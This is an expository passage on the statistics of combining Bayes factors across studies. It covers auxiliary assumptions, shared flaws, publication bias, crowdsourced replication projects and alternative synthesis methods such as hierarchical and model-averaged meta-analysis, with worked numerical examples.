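Let a be the probability that the study's hypothesis H is true if the theory is true, and b the probability that H is true if the theory is false. The probability of the data under each view of the theory is then a weighted average:

P(D | theory true) = a × P(D | H) + (1 − a) × P(D | H false)

P(D | theory false) = b × P(D | H) + (1 − b) × P(D | H false)

Dividing both lines by P(D | H false) brings in B, the study's Bayes factor for H against its complement. The ratio of the two lines is the Bayes factor for the theory:

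BF for the theory = (aB + 1 − a) / (bB + 1 − b)

The derivation assumes that the theory affects the data only by making H true or false. If the theory also predicted how steep the slope should be, the data would provide further evidence about the theory that the formula ignores. B must also be the Bayes factor for H against its complement, because H and its alternative must not overlap. A Bayes factor against the unconstrained hypothesis must be converted first.

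Suppose a is 0.9 and b is 0.3. A negative slope is very likely if the theory is true, but it would turn up 30% of the time even if the theory were false, perhaps because older people understate their risk-taking.

| Study's Bayes factor for H (B) | Bayes factor for the theory |
|---|---|
| 1/100 | 6.4 to 1 against |
| 1/10 | 3.8 to 1 against |
| 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 2.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.0 |

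As B grows, the Bayes factor for the theory approaches an upper limit of a/b, here 3. At B = 100 it is already so close that a vastly larger study with the same questionnaire would raise it by only about 2%. As B approaches 0, it falls towards a lower limit of (1 − a)/(1 − b), here 1/7. These limits prevent one enormous study from swamping the rest, as the Twin Register did in the project on children's self-control.

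The value of b depends on what rival theories predict. Hawthorne and Fitelson (2004) discuss an old puzzle: if evidence confirms a hypothesis, it also seems to confirm that hypothesis with any irrelevant claim added. Suppose the theory is that risk-taking falls with age because dopamine levels fall. A study of the slope can support this theory without testing the dopamine part, but the formula limits that support. Suppose a decline and the dopamine explanation each have a prior probability of 1/2, independently of each other, and every real decline shows up as a negative slope, so a is 1. The theory is false in three-quarters of the cases, and in a third of those there is still a decline, with some other cause. So b is 1/3, and a study with B = 100 gives the dopamine theory a Bayes factor of only 2.9.

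Complexity does not measure this. The ordering of three age groups has a complexity of 1/6 however many rival theories predict it. If every available theory of ageing implies a steady decline, b is high, and confirming the ordering does little to favour one theory over another. The previous section defended specific hypotheses on the grounds that risky predictions deserve more credit, but that defence applies only to predictions with a low b.

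### When the prediction fails

A failed prediction raises the question of what to blame. According to the Duhem–Quine thesis, named after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine, a result that contradicts a hypothesis never compels anyone to reject it, because the fault may lie in an auxiliary assumption. The philosopher Michael Strevens gave a Bayesian account of how the blame should divide, in a 2001 paper on auxiliary hypotheses. He isolated the effect of learning just one thing, that the theory and its auxiliaries are not both true. If the theory has prior probability t, and the auxiliaries have probability a given the theory, the theory's new probability is

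t(1 − a) / (1 − at)

With t = 0.5 and a = 0.9, the theory's probability drops to 0.09, while that of the auxiliaries, if they are independent of the theory, drops only from 0.9 to 0.82. With t = 0.9 and a = 0.6, the theory's probability drops only to 0.78, and that of the auxiliaries drops to 0.13. Whichever was less probable to begin with loses more probability. The theory's new probability in each case follows from the formula for its Bayes factor with B and b both zero, which leaves 1 − a.

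However, the theory and its auxiliaries may not be independent. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, object that Bayesian treatments of the Duhem–Quine thesis usually assume independence for convenience, when the two are often parts of one broader theory. Someone who believes that risk-taking is a stable trait that fades with age probably also believes that a questionnaire can measure it. In their model, this dependence between the hypothesis and an auxiliary theory tends to increase the support from a positive result if the hypothesis was improbable beforehand, and to reduce it if the hypothesis was already probable. Setting a and b separately allows for such a link, since the auxiliaries can be more likely to hold if the theory is true.

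### Ten studies of one theory

Suppose ten studies have separate participants and separate parameters, and each has B = 100. The product, 10²⁰, compares the study hypotheses being true in all ten with their being false in all ten. Reading it as support for the theory assumes that a is 1 and b is 0 in every study, so that no auxiliary assumption could have failed.

With a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, the result depends on how the auxiliary assumptions are related. If the study hypotheses are independent of each other given whether the theory is true, the ten Bayes factors of 2.93 for the theory multiply to about 47,000. If the study hypotheses are either all true or all false, the ten studies amount to one very large study with B = 10²⁰, and the formula gives a Bayes factor of 3 for the theory.

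| Auxiliary assumptions | Bayes factor for the theory |
|---|---|
| Cannot fail (a = 1, b = 0) | 10²⁰ |
| Separate in each of the ten studies | 47,000 |
| Shared within each of five methods, two studies each | 243 |
| Shared within each of two methods, five studies each | 9 |
| Shared by all ten studies | 3 |

A sceptic who gives the theory a 1% chance would raise that to 99.8% in the second row and 3% in the last. The number of studies hardly matters in the lower rows, because each method contributes a factor of about 3 however often researchers use it.

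These figures also depend heavily on b, which nobody knows precisely. With separate assumptions, the ten studies give about 1.5 billion if b is 0.1 and about 330 if b is 0.5. With shared assumptions, the range is much narrower, from 9 to 1.8. An analyst who reports the plain product as support for the theory is still, in effect, choosing values for a and b, and they are the most extreme ones.

The gap between 10²⁰ and 3 depends on what independence means. In *A Bayesian Account of Independent Evidence with Applications*, the philosopher Branden Fitelson makes precise C. S. Peirce's idea that two pieces of evidence support a hypothesis independently if learning one does not change how strongly the other supports it. He argues that this idea, with some further natural constraints, rules out all but a few ways of measuring support. Hawthorne and Fitelson consider this work a strong reason to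 prefer the likelihood ratio, which for a simple true-or-false hypothesis is the Bayes factor. Bayes factors multiply when the results are independent of each other both given the hypothesis and given its negation.

Independence in this sense is relative to a hypothesis. The ten results are independent relative to the study hypotheses, because once the true slopes are fixed, one sample carries no information about another. They may still be strongly dependent relative to the theory, because a result that supports one study's auxiliary assumptions also supports them in every other study that shares them.

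### Whether varied evidence confirms more

The table seems to support the usual advice to vary methods. According to what philosophers call the variety-of-evidence thesis, more diverse evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly, other things being equal. This thesis is the rationale for conceptual replication, but Bovens and Hartmann showed that it has exceptions.

In their model, a hypothesis has a testable consequence, which holds with probability a if the hypothesis is true and b if it is false. An instrument reports whether the consequence holds. The instrument is reliable, and always correct, with probability r. Otherwise it is a randomiser, which gives a positive report with fixed probability u whether or not the consequence holds. Two positive reports about the same consequence can come from one instrument used twice or from two independent instruments.

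Two positive reports from one instrument support the consequence more strongly than two from separate instruments whenever (1 − r)(1 − u) exceeds one half. If r and u are both 0.2, two reports from one instrument favour the consequence by 7.25 to 1, and two from separate instruments favour it by 5.06 to 1. A randomiser that seldom gives positive reports would rarely give two in a row, so two from the same instrument are good evidence that it works. With separate instruments, each report is evidence only about the reliability of the instrument that produced it.

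Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objected to the randomiser because a bad research method usually errs the same way each time. He instead treated an unreliable source as systematically biased, so that its reports are always positive or always negative. With the same numbers, a second positive report from the same instrument about the same consequence adds nothing, and the evidence stays at 2.25 to 1. Two separate instruments still give 5.06 to 1, so the more varied evidence provides stronger support.

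The thesis does not always hold. Claveau also allowed sources to be partly independent, and found that more independence could then weaken confirmation, though only if the sources were at least 82% likely to be unreliable. Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, kept the systematic bias and put the testable consequences back in the model. They proved that evidence always confirms a theory more strongly when the sources' flaws are fully independent than when they are fully shared. But testing a second, different consequence can confirm the theory less than testing the first one again, even with trustworthy sources.

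In one of their examples, the source is reliable with probability 0.75, a is 0.33, b is 0.01, and an unreliable source has a 33% chance of being biased towards positive reports. One positive report raises the probability of the hypothesis from 0.50 to 0.79. A second positive report from the same source leaves it at 0.79 if it concerns the same consequence, but lowers it to 0.67 if it concerns a different one. The drop occurs because each consequence is unlikely even if the hypothesis is true, so positive reports about two different consequences suggest bias. The probability that the source is biased towards positive reports rises from 0.08 to 0.39 after the first report and to 0.67 after the second.

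This kind of reversal can occur only when a + b is below 1, which means the prediction is more likely to fail if the theory is false than to succeed if it is true. Claveau and Grenier point out that such predictions are common, since many medical screening tests have this profile. The reversal occurs in 28% of their model's parameter space when the flaws are shared and 18% when they are independent, though real research need not be spread evenly over that space. In the running example, a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, so a + b is above 1 and a new prediction always adds more than a repeated one.

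A third, less extreme model, from Osimani and Landes's *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023), lets reliable studies make random errors and biased studies sometimes report negative results. The thesis still fails, but in a considerably smaller area. Repeating the same set-up is better only if the ratio of the false positive rate to the true positive rate is lower for biased studies than for reliable ones. The prior probability of bias makes no difference.

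Their summary, *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, illustrates the rule with a medical study that has a 5% false positive rate and 80% power, and a sponsored study that always detects a true effect. It puts the threshold for the sponsored study's false positive rate at 21%, which comes from dividing 20% by 95%, but the rates in the example give a threshold of 5/80, or 6.25%. Repetition therefore confirms more only if the sponsored study is barely biased. When bias is serious, which is what worries most reviewers, a different set-up confirms more.

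### Independent samples and independent flaws

Studies with different participants have independent samples but can still share flaws. Claveau considers evidence varied to the extent that its sources do not share possible reasons for being unreliable. In 2011, for example, the OPERA experiment reported neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light, but faulty equipment had caused the result. More data from the same detector would have repeated the error with greater precision. The ICARUS experiment had its own detector and found no such effect, but Claveau calls the two experiments only partially independent. They received the same beam of neutrinos, so a mistake about the beam would have affected both.

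Partial dependence of this kind weakens support for the theory more than one might expect. The ten studies with separate auxiliary assumptions gave a Bayes factor of 47,000 for the theory. If there is also a 1% chance that one flaw runs through all ten and makes every study's hypothesis true whether or not the theory is, the Bayes factor falls to 36. It falls to 7.7 if the chance is 5%, and to about 350 if the chance is only 0.1%. Larger samples do not help. Even if every study had B = 1,000,000, the Bayes factor for the theory would still be about 36 with a 1% chance of a common flaw.

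If the theory is false, ten separate coincidences are so improbable that a flaw shared by the studies, even an unlikely one, becomes the best explanation of the results. The Bayes factor for the theory can then be no larger than about one divided by the probability of such a flaw. To claim a Bayes factor of 47,000, a reviewer has to be very sure that no shared flaw exists, and ten questionnaire studies give little reason for that confidence.

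Overlapping participants make the product of the Bayes factors wrong before any question about the theory arises. Multiplying assumes that, once the true effects are fixed, the studies' chance errors are unrelated. If two papers analyse the same 100 people on the same measure and each reports a Bayes factor of 30, the product is 900, but the second paper contains no new data and the correct total is 30. With two different measures the problem is milder but remains, because a sample with unusually cautious older volunteers will tend to show a decline on both. If neither effect exists and the overlap makes the two estimates correlate at 0.5, both reach one-sided significance at the 5% level about 1.2% of the time. With unrelated samples this would happen 0.25% of the time, so multiplying makes the coincidence seem about five times rarer than it is.

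### Results that never appeared

Publication bias is a shared flaw that a reviewer can expect in almost any literature. Suppose researchers run 200 studies of an effect that does not exist, and journals publish only those that are significant in the predicted direction at the one-sided 5% level. About ten are published. Each has a Bayes factor between 1.9 and 2 for a positive effect against the unconstrained hypothesis, and their product favours a positive effect by about 800 to 1. Against the complement, the product is typically around 10¹⁷ to 1. All 200 studies together would typically have favoured the unconstrained hypothesis over a positive effect by more than 10²⁶ to 1. Every published Bayes factor is correct for its own data, but their product is misleading because it leaves out the unpublished studies.

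The correction is to ask how probable the result was given that it was published. Suppose a study reports a Bayes factor of 10 for a specific effect size over no effect, and that an effect of that size reaches significance half the time, while a null effect does so 5% of the time. If only significant results are published, the probability of the result under each hypothesis has to be divided by the chance of significance under that hypothesis. This multiplies the Bayes factor by 0.05/0.5, which reduces it from 10 to 1. The apparent evidence came from the result being significant, which was already certain given that it was published.

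In practice nobody knows how strict the filter was. Etz and Vandekerckhove (2016), in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Reproducibility Project*, averaged over four possibilities: no filter, a total ban on non-significant results, a constant lower rate of publication for them, and a rate that drops as the p-value rises above 0.05. They applied this method to 72 of the psychology studies that the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of researchers, had tried to replicate. Before the correction, 31 of the 72 original studies (43%) had a Bayes factor of at least 10 for an effect. After it, only 19 did (26%). No study gave strong evidence for the null hypothesis before or after the correction, so the main change was that some apparent support for an effect became ambiguous evidence.

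Such a correction may change little for a single study, but it compounds when Bayes factors are multiplied across studies. If the filter has doubled each of ten Bayes factors, their product is 1,024 times too large. This happens even when the studies are independent, because each passed through the same filter separately.

Etz and Vandekerckhove concluded that small samples and publication bias can adequately explain why so many of the replications found weaker effects than the originals. A common competing explanation is that unnoticed differences in procedure or participants changed the effect. It is hard to separate the two explanations by comparing old studies with new ones, because the studies differ in many ways at once. Researchers would need to vary the design deliberately while holding everything else constant.

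### Fifteen teams and five hypotheses

Landy, Jia and colleagues (2020) did this in *Crowdsourcing hypothesis tests*. Fifteen research teams independently designed materials to study the same five research questions, about moral judgement, negotiation and implicit cognition (mental processes outside a person's awareness or control). Landy and colleagues then recruited two samples, totalling more than 15,000 people, and randomly assigned each participant to one version of each study, so the versions differed in their materials and not in who took part. The project ran every version and reported the results together, so journals did not select which ones to publish.

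For four of the five hypotheses, materials from different teams produced statistically significant effects in opposite directions. Even for the hypothesis with the narrowest range, estimates ran from −0.37 to +0.26 standard deviations.

To see how such a range would affect a Bayes factor, suppose two ordinary experiments each have 100 people in each of two groups, and one team's materials yield an estimate of 0.26 and another's −0.37. With a wide prior, the first favours a positive effect over its complement by about 29 to 1, and the second favours the complement by about 220 to 1. The choice of materials alone makes the Bayes factors differ about 6,500-fold. Some of the range is sampling error, since the highest and lowest of many estimates tend to exaggerate the true spread. But sampling error doesn't explain all of it, because the project's Bayesian analyses found strong evidence that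 the true effects differed between designs for all five hypotheses.

If a reviewer applies the formula to these two results with a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, the first gives 2.8 to 1 for the theory and the second gives 6.7 to 1 against it. The gap between them shrinks from 6,500-fold to 19-fold because the formula allows for the possibility that a set of materials has failed to test the theory. A reviewer who found only one of the two results could still end up favoring or doubting the theory, depending on which one it was.

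Quentin Gronau, Alexander Ly and others designed and registered in advance the Bayesian analysis of the whole project, which pooled the designs for each hypothesis. Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, another member of that team, reports in his Bayesian Spectacles synopsis, *Crowdsourcing Hypothesis Tests*, that the analysis found compelling evidence for Hypotheses 2 and 3, moderate evidence against Hypotheses 1 and 4, and strong evidence against Hypothesis 5. The conventional analysis agreed except on Hypothesis 5, where it found a very small but significant effect in the predicted direction. The researchers who had proposed Hypothesis 5 accepted the Bayesian verdict because the effect was so small and varied so much between designs.

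These verdicts concern effects aggregated over designs, so they can favor a hypothesis even when the joint hypothesis that its prediction holds in every design is false. Two of the five hypotheses had compelling overall support, but four of the five had significant effects in both directions. At least one supported hypothesis must therefore have had a significant effect opposite to its prediction with some team's materials. A large enough study with those materials would have produced a strong Bayes factor against that hypothesis.

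Reviewers cannot solve this by relying on the most capable laboratories, because differences in the teams' skill at designing materials explained practically none of the variation. The hypothesis under test explained a considerable share, which is why pooling across designs was informative. Landy and colleagues also surveyed other scientists, whose forecasts correlated with the results both across hypotheses and between different designs for the same hypothesis. Researchers can therefore predict to some extent which materials will show an effect, so an analyst who has to assign values to a and b can do better than guess.

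## Ways to reduce the distortion, and other methods of synthesis

Some remedies keep the product of Bayes factors but change what goes into it. Others replace the product with a method used to answer a different question, and that method usually requires effects on a common scale.

### Testing one constraint at a time

A hypothesis with several constraints loses support in weak studies because at least one estimate usually has the wrong sign. Volker and Klugkist recommend splitting such a hypothesis and testing each part against its own complement. For example, "all three coefficients are positive" becomes three directional hypotheses, each with a complexity of 1/2.

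If each coefficient has a noncentrality of 0.2, as in their studies of 25 participants, the rough calculation used earlier gives an expected log product after 20 studies of −6.6 for the whole hypothesis against its complement, or roughly 700 to 1 against the hypothesis. For each of its parts, the expected log product is +7.2, or roughly 1,300 to 1 in favor.

Splitting also shows where a theory fails. In the project on children's self-control, a separate comparison of the younger children with their mothers would have given evidence of more than 900 to 1 against the prediction that children report more problems, whatever the Twin Register showed about parents and teachers.

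This leaves the analyst with several verdicts and no single figure for the theory. Multiplying the parts' Bayes factors would not provide one, because the product would compare "all three positive in every study" with "all three negative in every study". It is safer to combine the parts' probabilities. If these are 0.98, 0.95 and 0.90, the parts' chances of failing add up to 0.17, so all three hold with a probability of at least 0.83. These probabilities still assume that each part holds in every study or in none.

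Each part is also subject to the random walk that affects any direction tested against its complement. If 25 studies cover three unrelated effects, none of which exists, there is a 78% chance that at least one part gains support of more than 10 to 1. Splitting therefore helps most when the effects are real and the studies are weak.

### Two alternatives, or a boundary above zero

Volker and Klugkist suggest three ways of dealing with that random walk. One is to test the hypothesis that the effect is exactly zero, but they warn that this brings back the sensitivity to the prior's width and may make weak studies more misleading. Another is to test against both the complement and the unconstrained hypothesis, and to accept a verdict only if both tests agree.

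Requiring both comparisons to support a hypothesis is a demanding standard, even when the hypothesis is true. After 25 studies with a noncentrality of 0.2, the log product for a true positive effect averages about +9 against the complement and −3.5 against the unconstrained hypothesis. If the effect is zero, the first figure is equally likely to be positive or negative, with a typical size of 9, and the second averages −7.7. Support against the complement alone can therefore come from a small real effect or from no effect, and only larger studies can separate the two. Both comparisons can also support a false hypothesis, as they did in simulation 8, where one of three predicted effects was zero. For such cases, Volker and Klugkist recommend checking whether one of the individual estimates fluctuates around zero from study to study while the others do not.

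Their remaining suggestion is to move the boundary from zero to the smallest effect that would matter. Suppose that is 0.1 standard deviations and that every study compares two groups of 100 people, which gives a standard error of 0.14. The boundary then lies 0.7 standard errors above zero. If the prior is centred on the boundary, the log Bayes factor is expected to fall by 1.29 per study when the true effect is zero and to rise by the same amount when it is 0.2. Over 25 studies the expected totals are −32 and +32, so the two cases are easy to tell apart.

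The random walk still occurs, but now for true effects close to 0.1. A wrong verdict there matters less, because an effect of that size is on the border of mattering. The remedy also needs studies large enough to tell 0.1 from zero. With ten people per group, the expected loss for a zero effect is only 0.4 per study, and the expected total of −10 after 25 studies is about as large as its chance variation.

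Two details can undo the gain. If the prior stays centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, the claim that the effect exceeds 0.1 has a complexity of 0.42 instead of 0.5. This multiplies each study's Bayes factor for the claim over its complement by about 1.4, and the product over 25 studies by nearly 3,000. The analyst also has to define a small effect in each study's units, such as questionnaire points or pumps of a balloon. Volker and Klugkist did not simulate this option.

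### One specification, chosen in advance

If every study tests a hypothesis of the same complexity, no study can dominate the combined result merely because of how the analyst phrased its prediction. The slope study and the age-group study could both test whether a straight line fitted to the data falls with age. Each hypothesis would then have a complexity of 1/2.

Choosing the specification before seeing the results matters as much as making it uniform, because picking whichever of two measures gave the stronger result can build up support for a nonexistent effect. Reviewers of published work cannot register hypotheses before the data exist, but they can write them from the methods sections before reading the results.

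A common specification has to be one that every study can test, so it is often the vaguest. If a theory predicts a steady decline through adulthood, a test of the slope can support the theory even when the data peak in middle age. An analyst can also test the more precise prediction in a second synthesis, using only the studies that have the data to test it.

A software default can also set the specification without the user intending it. The `pbf` function in the R package bain computes a product Bayes factor from effect sizes, sampling variances and sample sizes. According to its R Documentation page, *pbf {bain}*, it tests the hypothesis "y = 0" unless the user writes another. The default therefore gives a product Bayes factor for the null hypothesis, the case in which the width of each study's prior matters most.

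### Weighting studies by power

Volker and Klugkist raise the possibility of weighting studies by their power, so that a few outlying results would matter less, but they do not test it. The simplest version would multiply each study's log Bayes factor by a weight before adding up the results.

Suppose a synthesis compares a true hypothesis with the unconstrained hypothesis, using ten studies with a noncentrality of 0.2 and two with a noncentrality of 2. The ten weak studies contribute an expected −1.4 to the total log Bayes factor and the two strong ones contribute +1.2, so the expected total is −0.2, which favors the unconstrained hypothesis. If the studies are weighted in proportion to their power, about 5% for the weak ones and 52% for the strong ones, the strong studies keep full weight, the weak ones get a tenth, and the expected total becomes about +1.05.

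Weights cannot help when all the studies are weak, because a negative log Bayes factor stays negative when multiplied by a positive weight. The weighted total is also no longer a Bayes factor for the joint hypothesis, and its size depends on how the analyst scales the weights. Power depends on the unknown true effect, and estimating power from each study's own result would give extra weight to studies that happened to overestimate the effect. The analyst would have to base the weights on an effect size chosen on other grounds, such as earlier research or the smallest effect of interest.

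### Average strength and agreement

The size of a product partly reflects the number of studies. Klaassen and colleagues therefore report the geometric mean of the Bayes factors instead, together with two further figures:

- The evidence rate is the share of Bayes factors that fall on the same side of 1 as the geometric mean.
- The stability rate is the share that favour the same hypothesis more strongly than the geometric mean does.

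Three of their invented sets of six people show why one figure is not enough, because the Bayes factors in each set have the same product, 64, and the same geometric mean, 2.

| Individual Bayes factors | Evidence rate | Stability rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.40, 2.70, 1.80, 2.10, 1.60, 2.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 6.40, 1.40, 1.80, 1.40, 1.60, 1.77 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| 0.90, 0.93, 0.85, 0.88, 6.30, 16.23 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

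In the top row, everyone's data support the hypothesis to a similar degree. In the middle row, everyone's data support it, but one person supplies much of the total. In the bottom row, four of the six people's data lean slightly against the hypothesis, and the average is favourable only because of the other two. Klaassen and colleagues interpret the geometric mean as the Bayes factor to expect from the next person. That would be a poor guess for the bottom row, where most people's Bayes factors are just below 1.

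They applied the three measures to an experiment by Zedelius, Veling and Aarts, in which 26 people tried to remember five words for a high or low reward, under weak or strong distraction. The conventional analysis of group averages supported an ordering of the four conditions that put high rewards ahead of low ones and, within each reward level, weak distraction ahead of strong. When this ordering was tested person by person against the unconstrained hypothesis, the geometric mean of the Bayes factors was 0.91, which corresponds to a product of about 12 to 1 against the ordering. Yet the evidence rate was only 0.35. Seventeen people's data favoured the ordering, but the other nine's counted against it strongly enough to outweigh them.

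Klaassen and colleagues also tested the measures in simulations of a complete ordering of eight conditions, with seven trials in each. When everyone followed the ordering, samples of more than 30 people almost always had an evidence rate above 0.9. When only half did, the geometric mean usually favoured the complement, because a person who follows such an exact ordering can easily appear to break it by chance, while a person who does not follow it rarely appears to. The evidence rate settled near 0.5, which showed that the sample was mixed.

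None of these measures corrects for a weak study. The geometric mean is always on the same side of 1 as the product, so it favours the wrong hypothesis whenever the product does. It also doesn't show how much evidence there is, since six studies and sixty studies can both have a geometric mean of 2. A low evidence rate doesn't necessarily mean that the true effects differ. With a noncentrality of 0.2, only 58% of studies favour the true direction over its complement, even if the true effect has that direction in every study.

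### Whether every effect has the same sign

Hierarchical models can address the same question as the product of Bayes factors while letting studies inform one another. Gronau, Heck and colleagues (2021), in *A Primer on Bayesian Model-Averaged Meta-Analysis*, describe the version that Rouder, Haaf and colleagues proposed in 2019. It starts with the random-effects model and adds the hypothesis that every study's effect is positive, which rules out negative values for both the average effect μ and the individual effects. The analyst then compares this constrained model with the unconstrained one.

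The main difference from the product is the prior. The product treats the studies' effects as unrelated, so the prior probability that all five are positive, called the complexity, is 1/32. Under a hierarchical prior the effects are similar, so if one is positive, the others probably are too. For example, suppose five studies each estimate an effect of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.2. Let μ, the mean of the true effects, have a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, and let τ, their standard deviation, be 0.1. For comparison, each unrelated effect has the same normal prior as μ.

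| | Unrelated effects (product) | Related effects (hierarchical) |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability that all five are positive | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| Posterior probability that all five are positive | 0.14 | 0.48 |
| Bayes factor against the unconstrained hypothesis | 4.6 | 1.2 |

The hierarchical model gives a smaller Bayes factor for the claim that all five effects are positive, but a higher posterior probability. If the effects were expected to be similar, five positive effects were already fairly likely, so observing them adds little evidence. The probability is higher because each estimate is also informed by the other four.

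This borrowing also protects against the accumulation of weak studies. When effects barely vary, the prior probability that they are all positive stays near 1/2 however many studies there are. Multiplying the Bayes factors from the 150 studies of 25 participants described earlier gave about a billion to one against a positive effect, although the true effect was positive. A hierarchical model with almost no variation would treat them much like one large study, giving a fit of about 0.999 and a Bayes factor close to 2 in favour of a positive effect.

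A hierarchical model requires effect sizes on a common scale, and the analyst must choose a prior for τ, the between-study standard deviation, which determines how much the studies inform one another. A normal distribution may also describe the effects poorly if they form separate groups, such as those from questionnaires and from behavioural tasks.

### Whether the average effect is zero

Gronau and colleagues offer a method for the many reviewers who want to know about the average effect. It is one of the two hybrid models that Mulder and van Aert compared with the product on the language-disorder data. The analyst considers four models, each with a prior probability of 0.25: a common effect of zero, a common effect of unknown size, varying effects that average zero, and varying effects with an unknown average.

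Suppose the data change these probabilities to 0.15, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.35. The models with a non-zero average now have a total probability of 0.75 and the others 0.25. The odds have gone from 1 to 3, so the Bayes factor for an average effect is 3. Grouping the same four models by whether effects vary gives a probability of 0.45 for variation and 0.55 for no variation, a Bayes factor of 1.2 against variation. The analyst does not have to decide beforehand whether the effects vary.

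Gronau and colleagues' real example is a 2008 experiment by Mazar and colleagues, who found that people cheated less on a problem-solving task after recalling the Ten Commandments than after recalling ten books. When 19 laboratories repeated it, the average difference was 0.04 standard deviations in the opposite direction (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.12). Gronau and colleagues tried three priors for the average effect.

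| Prior for the average effect | Bayes factor for no average effect |
|---|---|
| Centred on zero, either direction | 8.7 |
| Centred on zero, predicted direction only | 48 |
| Centred on a predicted effect of 0.35, predicted direction only | 200 |

The choice of prior changes the strength of the evidence 23-fold but not its direction. The more precisely a prior predicts less cheating, the worse it fits a result that shows slightly more cheating.

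Multiplying the Bayes factors from the same laboratories gives a very different result. With a wide prior in each laboratory, their published estimates give Bayes factors for "the reminder reduces cheating" versus its complement that multiply to about 80,000 to 1 against a reduction. Taken literally, the product overwhelmingly favours the claim that the reminder increased cheating in all 19 laboratories over the claim that it reduced cheating in all 19. Pooling the estimates gives only about 5 to 1 that the average effect was an increase, and the model-averaged analysis favours no effect at all. The product behaved as the random walk predicts for an effect near zero.

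Model averaging has weaknesses too. A Bayes factor that averages over several models depends on their prior probabilities, unlike an ordinary Bayes factor between two models. Giving the common-effect null model a prior probability of 0.70 raised the Bayes factor from 8.7 to 13, and giving that probability instead to the model of varying effects with an unknown average raised it to 18. Critics also doubt that varying effects would ever average exactly zero. Gronau and colleagues defend including a zero-average model as an approximation, and as a check without which one clear result could suggest an effect across all studies. The method needs effects on a common scale, and its basic version does not correct for publication bias.

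Ease of use has probably affected which methods researchers choose. *Meta-Analysis with JASP, Part II* (2025) notes that most tools for Bayesian meta-analysis require programming in R, and presents an extension of JASP, a free program with a graphical interface, that requires no programming.

### Information criteria in place of Bayes factors

Kuiper also developed a form of evidence synthesis that uses no prior distributions for the parameters. It relies on an information criterion, which scores a hypothesis by how well its best-fitting parameter values explain the data, minus a penalty for flexibility. The penalty is 1 for an unconstrained effect and 1/2 for an effect restricted to one direction, because the restriction matters only about half the time. The log of the relative support for a direction over the unconstrained hypothesis is the difference in log likelihood plus the 1/2 difference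 in penalty. Like a Bayes factor against the unconstrained hypothesis, this relative support has a ceiling, which is e^0.5, or about 1.65, per study.

The method has two main versions. The added-evidence version sums both the log likelihoods and the penalties over studies, so each study that agrees with the theory adds to the support. The equal-evidence version sums the log likelihoods but averages the penalties, on the reasoning that several small studies should count about as much as one study with all their participants. If ten studies all have estimates in the predicted direction, the reward for a specific prediction compounds to support of e^5, or 148 to 1, in the added-evidence version. The equal-evidence version counts that reward only once, so the support stays at 1.65 to 1.

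The added-evidence version avoids the product's tendency to reject small true effects. With a noncentrality of 0.2, its log support for a positive effect over the unconstrained hypothesis grows by an expected 0.32 per study, whereas the log Bayes factor falls by 0.14. However, the log support also grows by 0.25 per study when the effect is exactly zero, because zero lies on the edge of the permitted range and fits the hypothesis almost perfectly. Support for a positive effect is therefore little more than evidence that the effect is not negative.

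### A simulation in which the product did well

In *A tutorial on aggregating evidence from conceptual replication studies*, Van Lissa, Clapper and Kuiper (2024) compared the product Bayes factor with random-effects meta-analysis, meta-analysis of individual participants' data, and vote counting, which tallies how many studies support a claim. The product had high overall accuracy. Despite its poor record with weak studies, it had greater sensitivity (the share of true hypotheses it supported), but its specificity (the share of false hypotheses it declined to support) was lower.

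Both findings can hold, because weak studies distort the product of Bayes factors in some comparisons but not in others. They push the product against a true hypothesis when the alternative is the unconstrained hypothesis or when the true hypothesis has several constraints. When one direction is tested against its complement, the product tends to detect even very small effects, but it also often supports effects that do not exist, as in van Wonderen and colleagues' simulation. Van Lissa and colleagues also recommend the product mainly for syntheses with few studies, where a small expected loss per study adds up to little.

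Overall accuracy depends on how often the tested hypotheses are true. Suppose one method has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.50, and a second has a sensitivity of 0.40 and a specificity of 0.97. If half the hypotheses are true, the first method is right 73% of the time and the second 69%. If only a quarter are true, the first is right 61% of the time and the second 83%. In a field where many tested hypotheses are false, a reviewer should therefore give more weight to the first method's low specificity than to overall accuracy.

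Van Lissa and colleagues add that the methods answer different questions, as the table sets out.

| Method | Question | Needs a common scale |
|---|---|---|
| Product Bayes factor | Does each study's own hypothesis hold in that study? | No |
| Hierarchical model with a sign constraint | Do all the studies' effects have the same sign? | Yes |
| Model-averaged meta-analysis | Is the average effect zero, and do effects vary? | Yes |
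| Information-criterion synthesis | Which hypothesis best balances fit and flexibility across the studies? | No |

If the studies' effects can be put on one scale, a reviewer can run several of these methods and compare the results. Otherwise, the main options are the product of the Bayes factors and the information criterion, and the details reported alongside the total matter more.

### What to report beside the pooled figure

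The 19 laboratories show how much a few extra numbers can add. The prediction is that the reminder reduces cheating.

| Quantity | Result for the prediction |
|---|---|
| Product against the complement | 80,000 to 1 against |
| Product against the unconstrained hypothesis | 23,000 to 1 against |
| Geometric mean against the complement | 1.8 to 1 against |
| Laboratories with estimates in the wrong direction | 11 of 19, and one at zero |
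| Product against the complement without the most contrary laboratory | 2,200 to 1 against |
| Pooled odds on the direction of the average effect | 5 to 1 against |

A reader who saw only the top row would conclude that the reminder backfires. Testing against both alternatives does not reveal the problem here, because both products indicate that the prediction fails. The geometric mean, the near-even split between laboratories and the pooled odds show that the evidence for a reversed effect is weak.

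For each study, a synthesis should state the hypothesis in words, the alternative, the prior, and the fit and complexity, which readers need to convert the Bayes factor from one alternative to another. Along with the combined Bayes factor, it should describe the joint alternative and give the Bayes factor against the hypothesis that the prediction fails in at least one study. If the theory has several parts, the synthesis should show which studies tested each part and the results for each.

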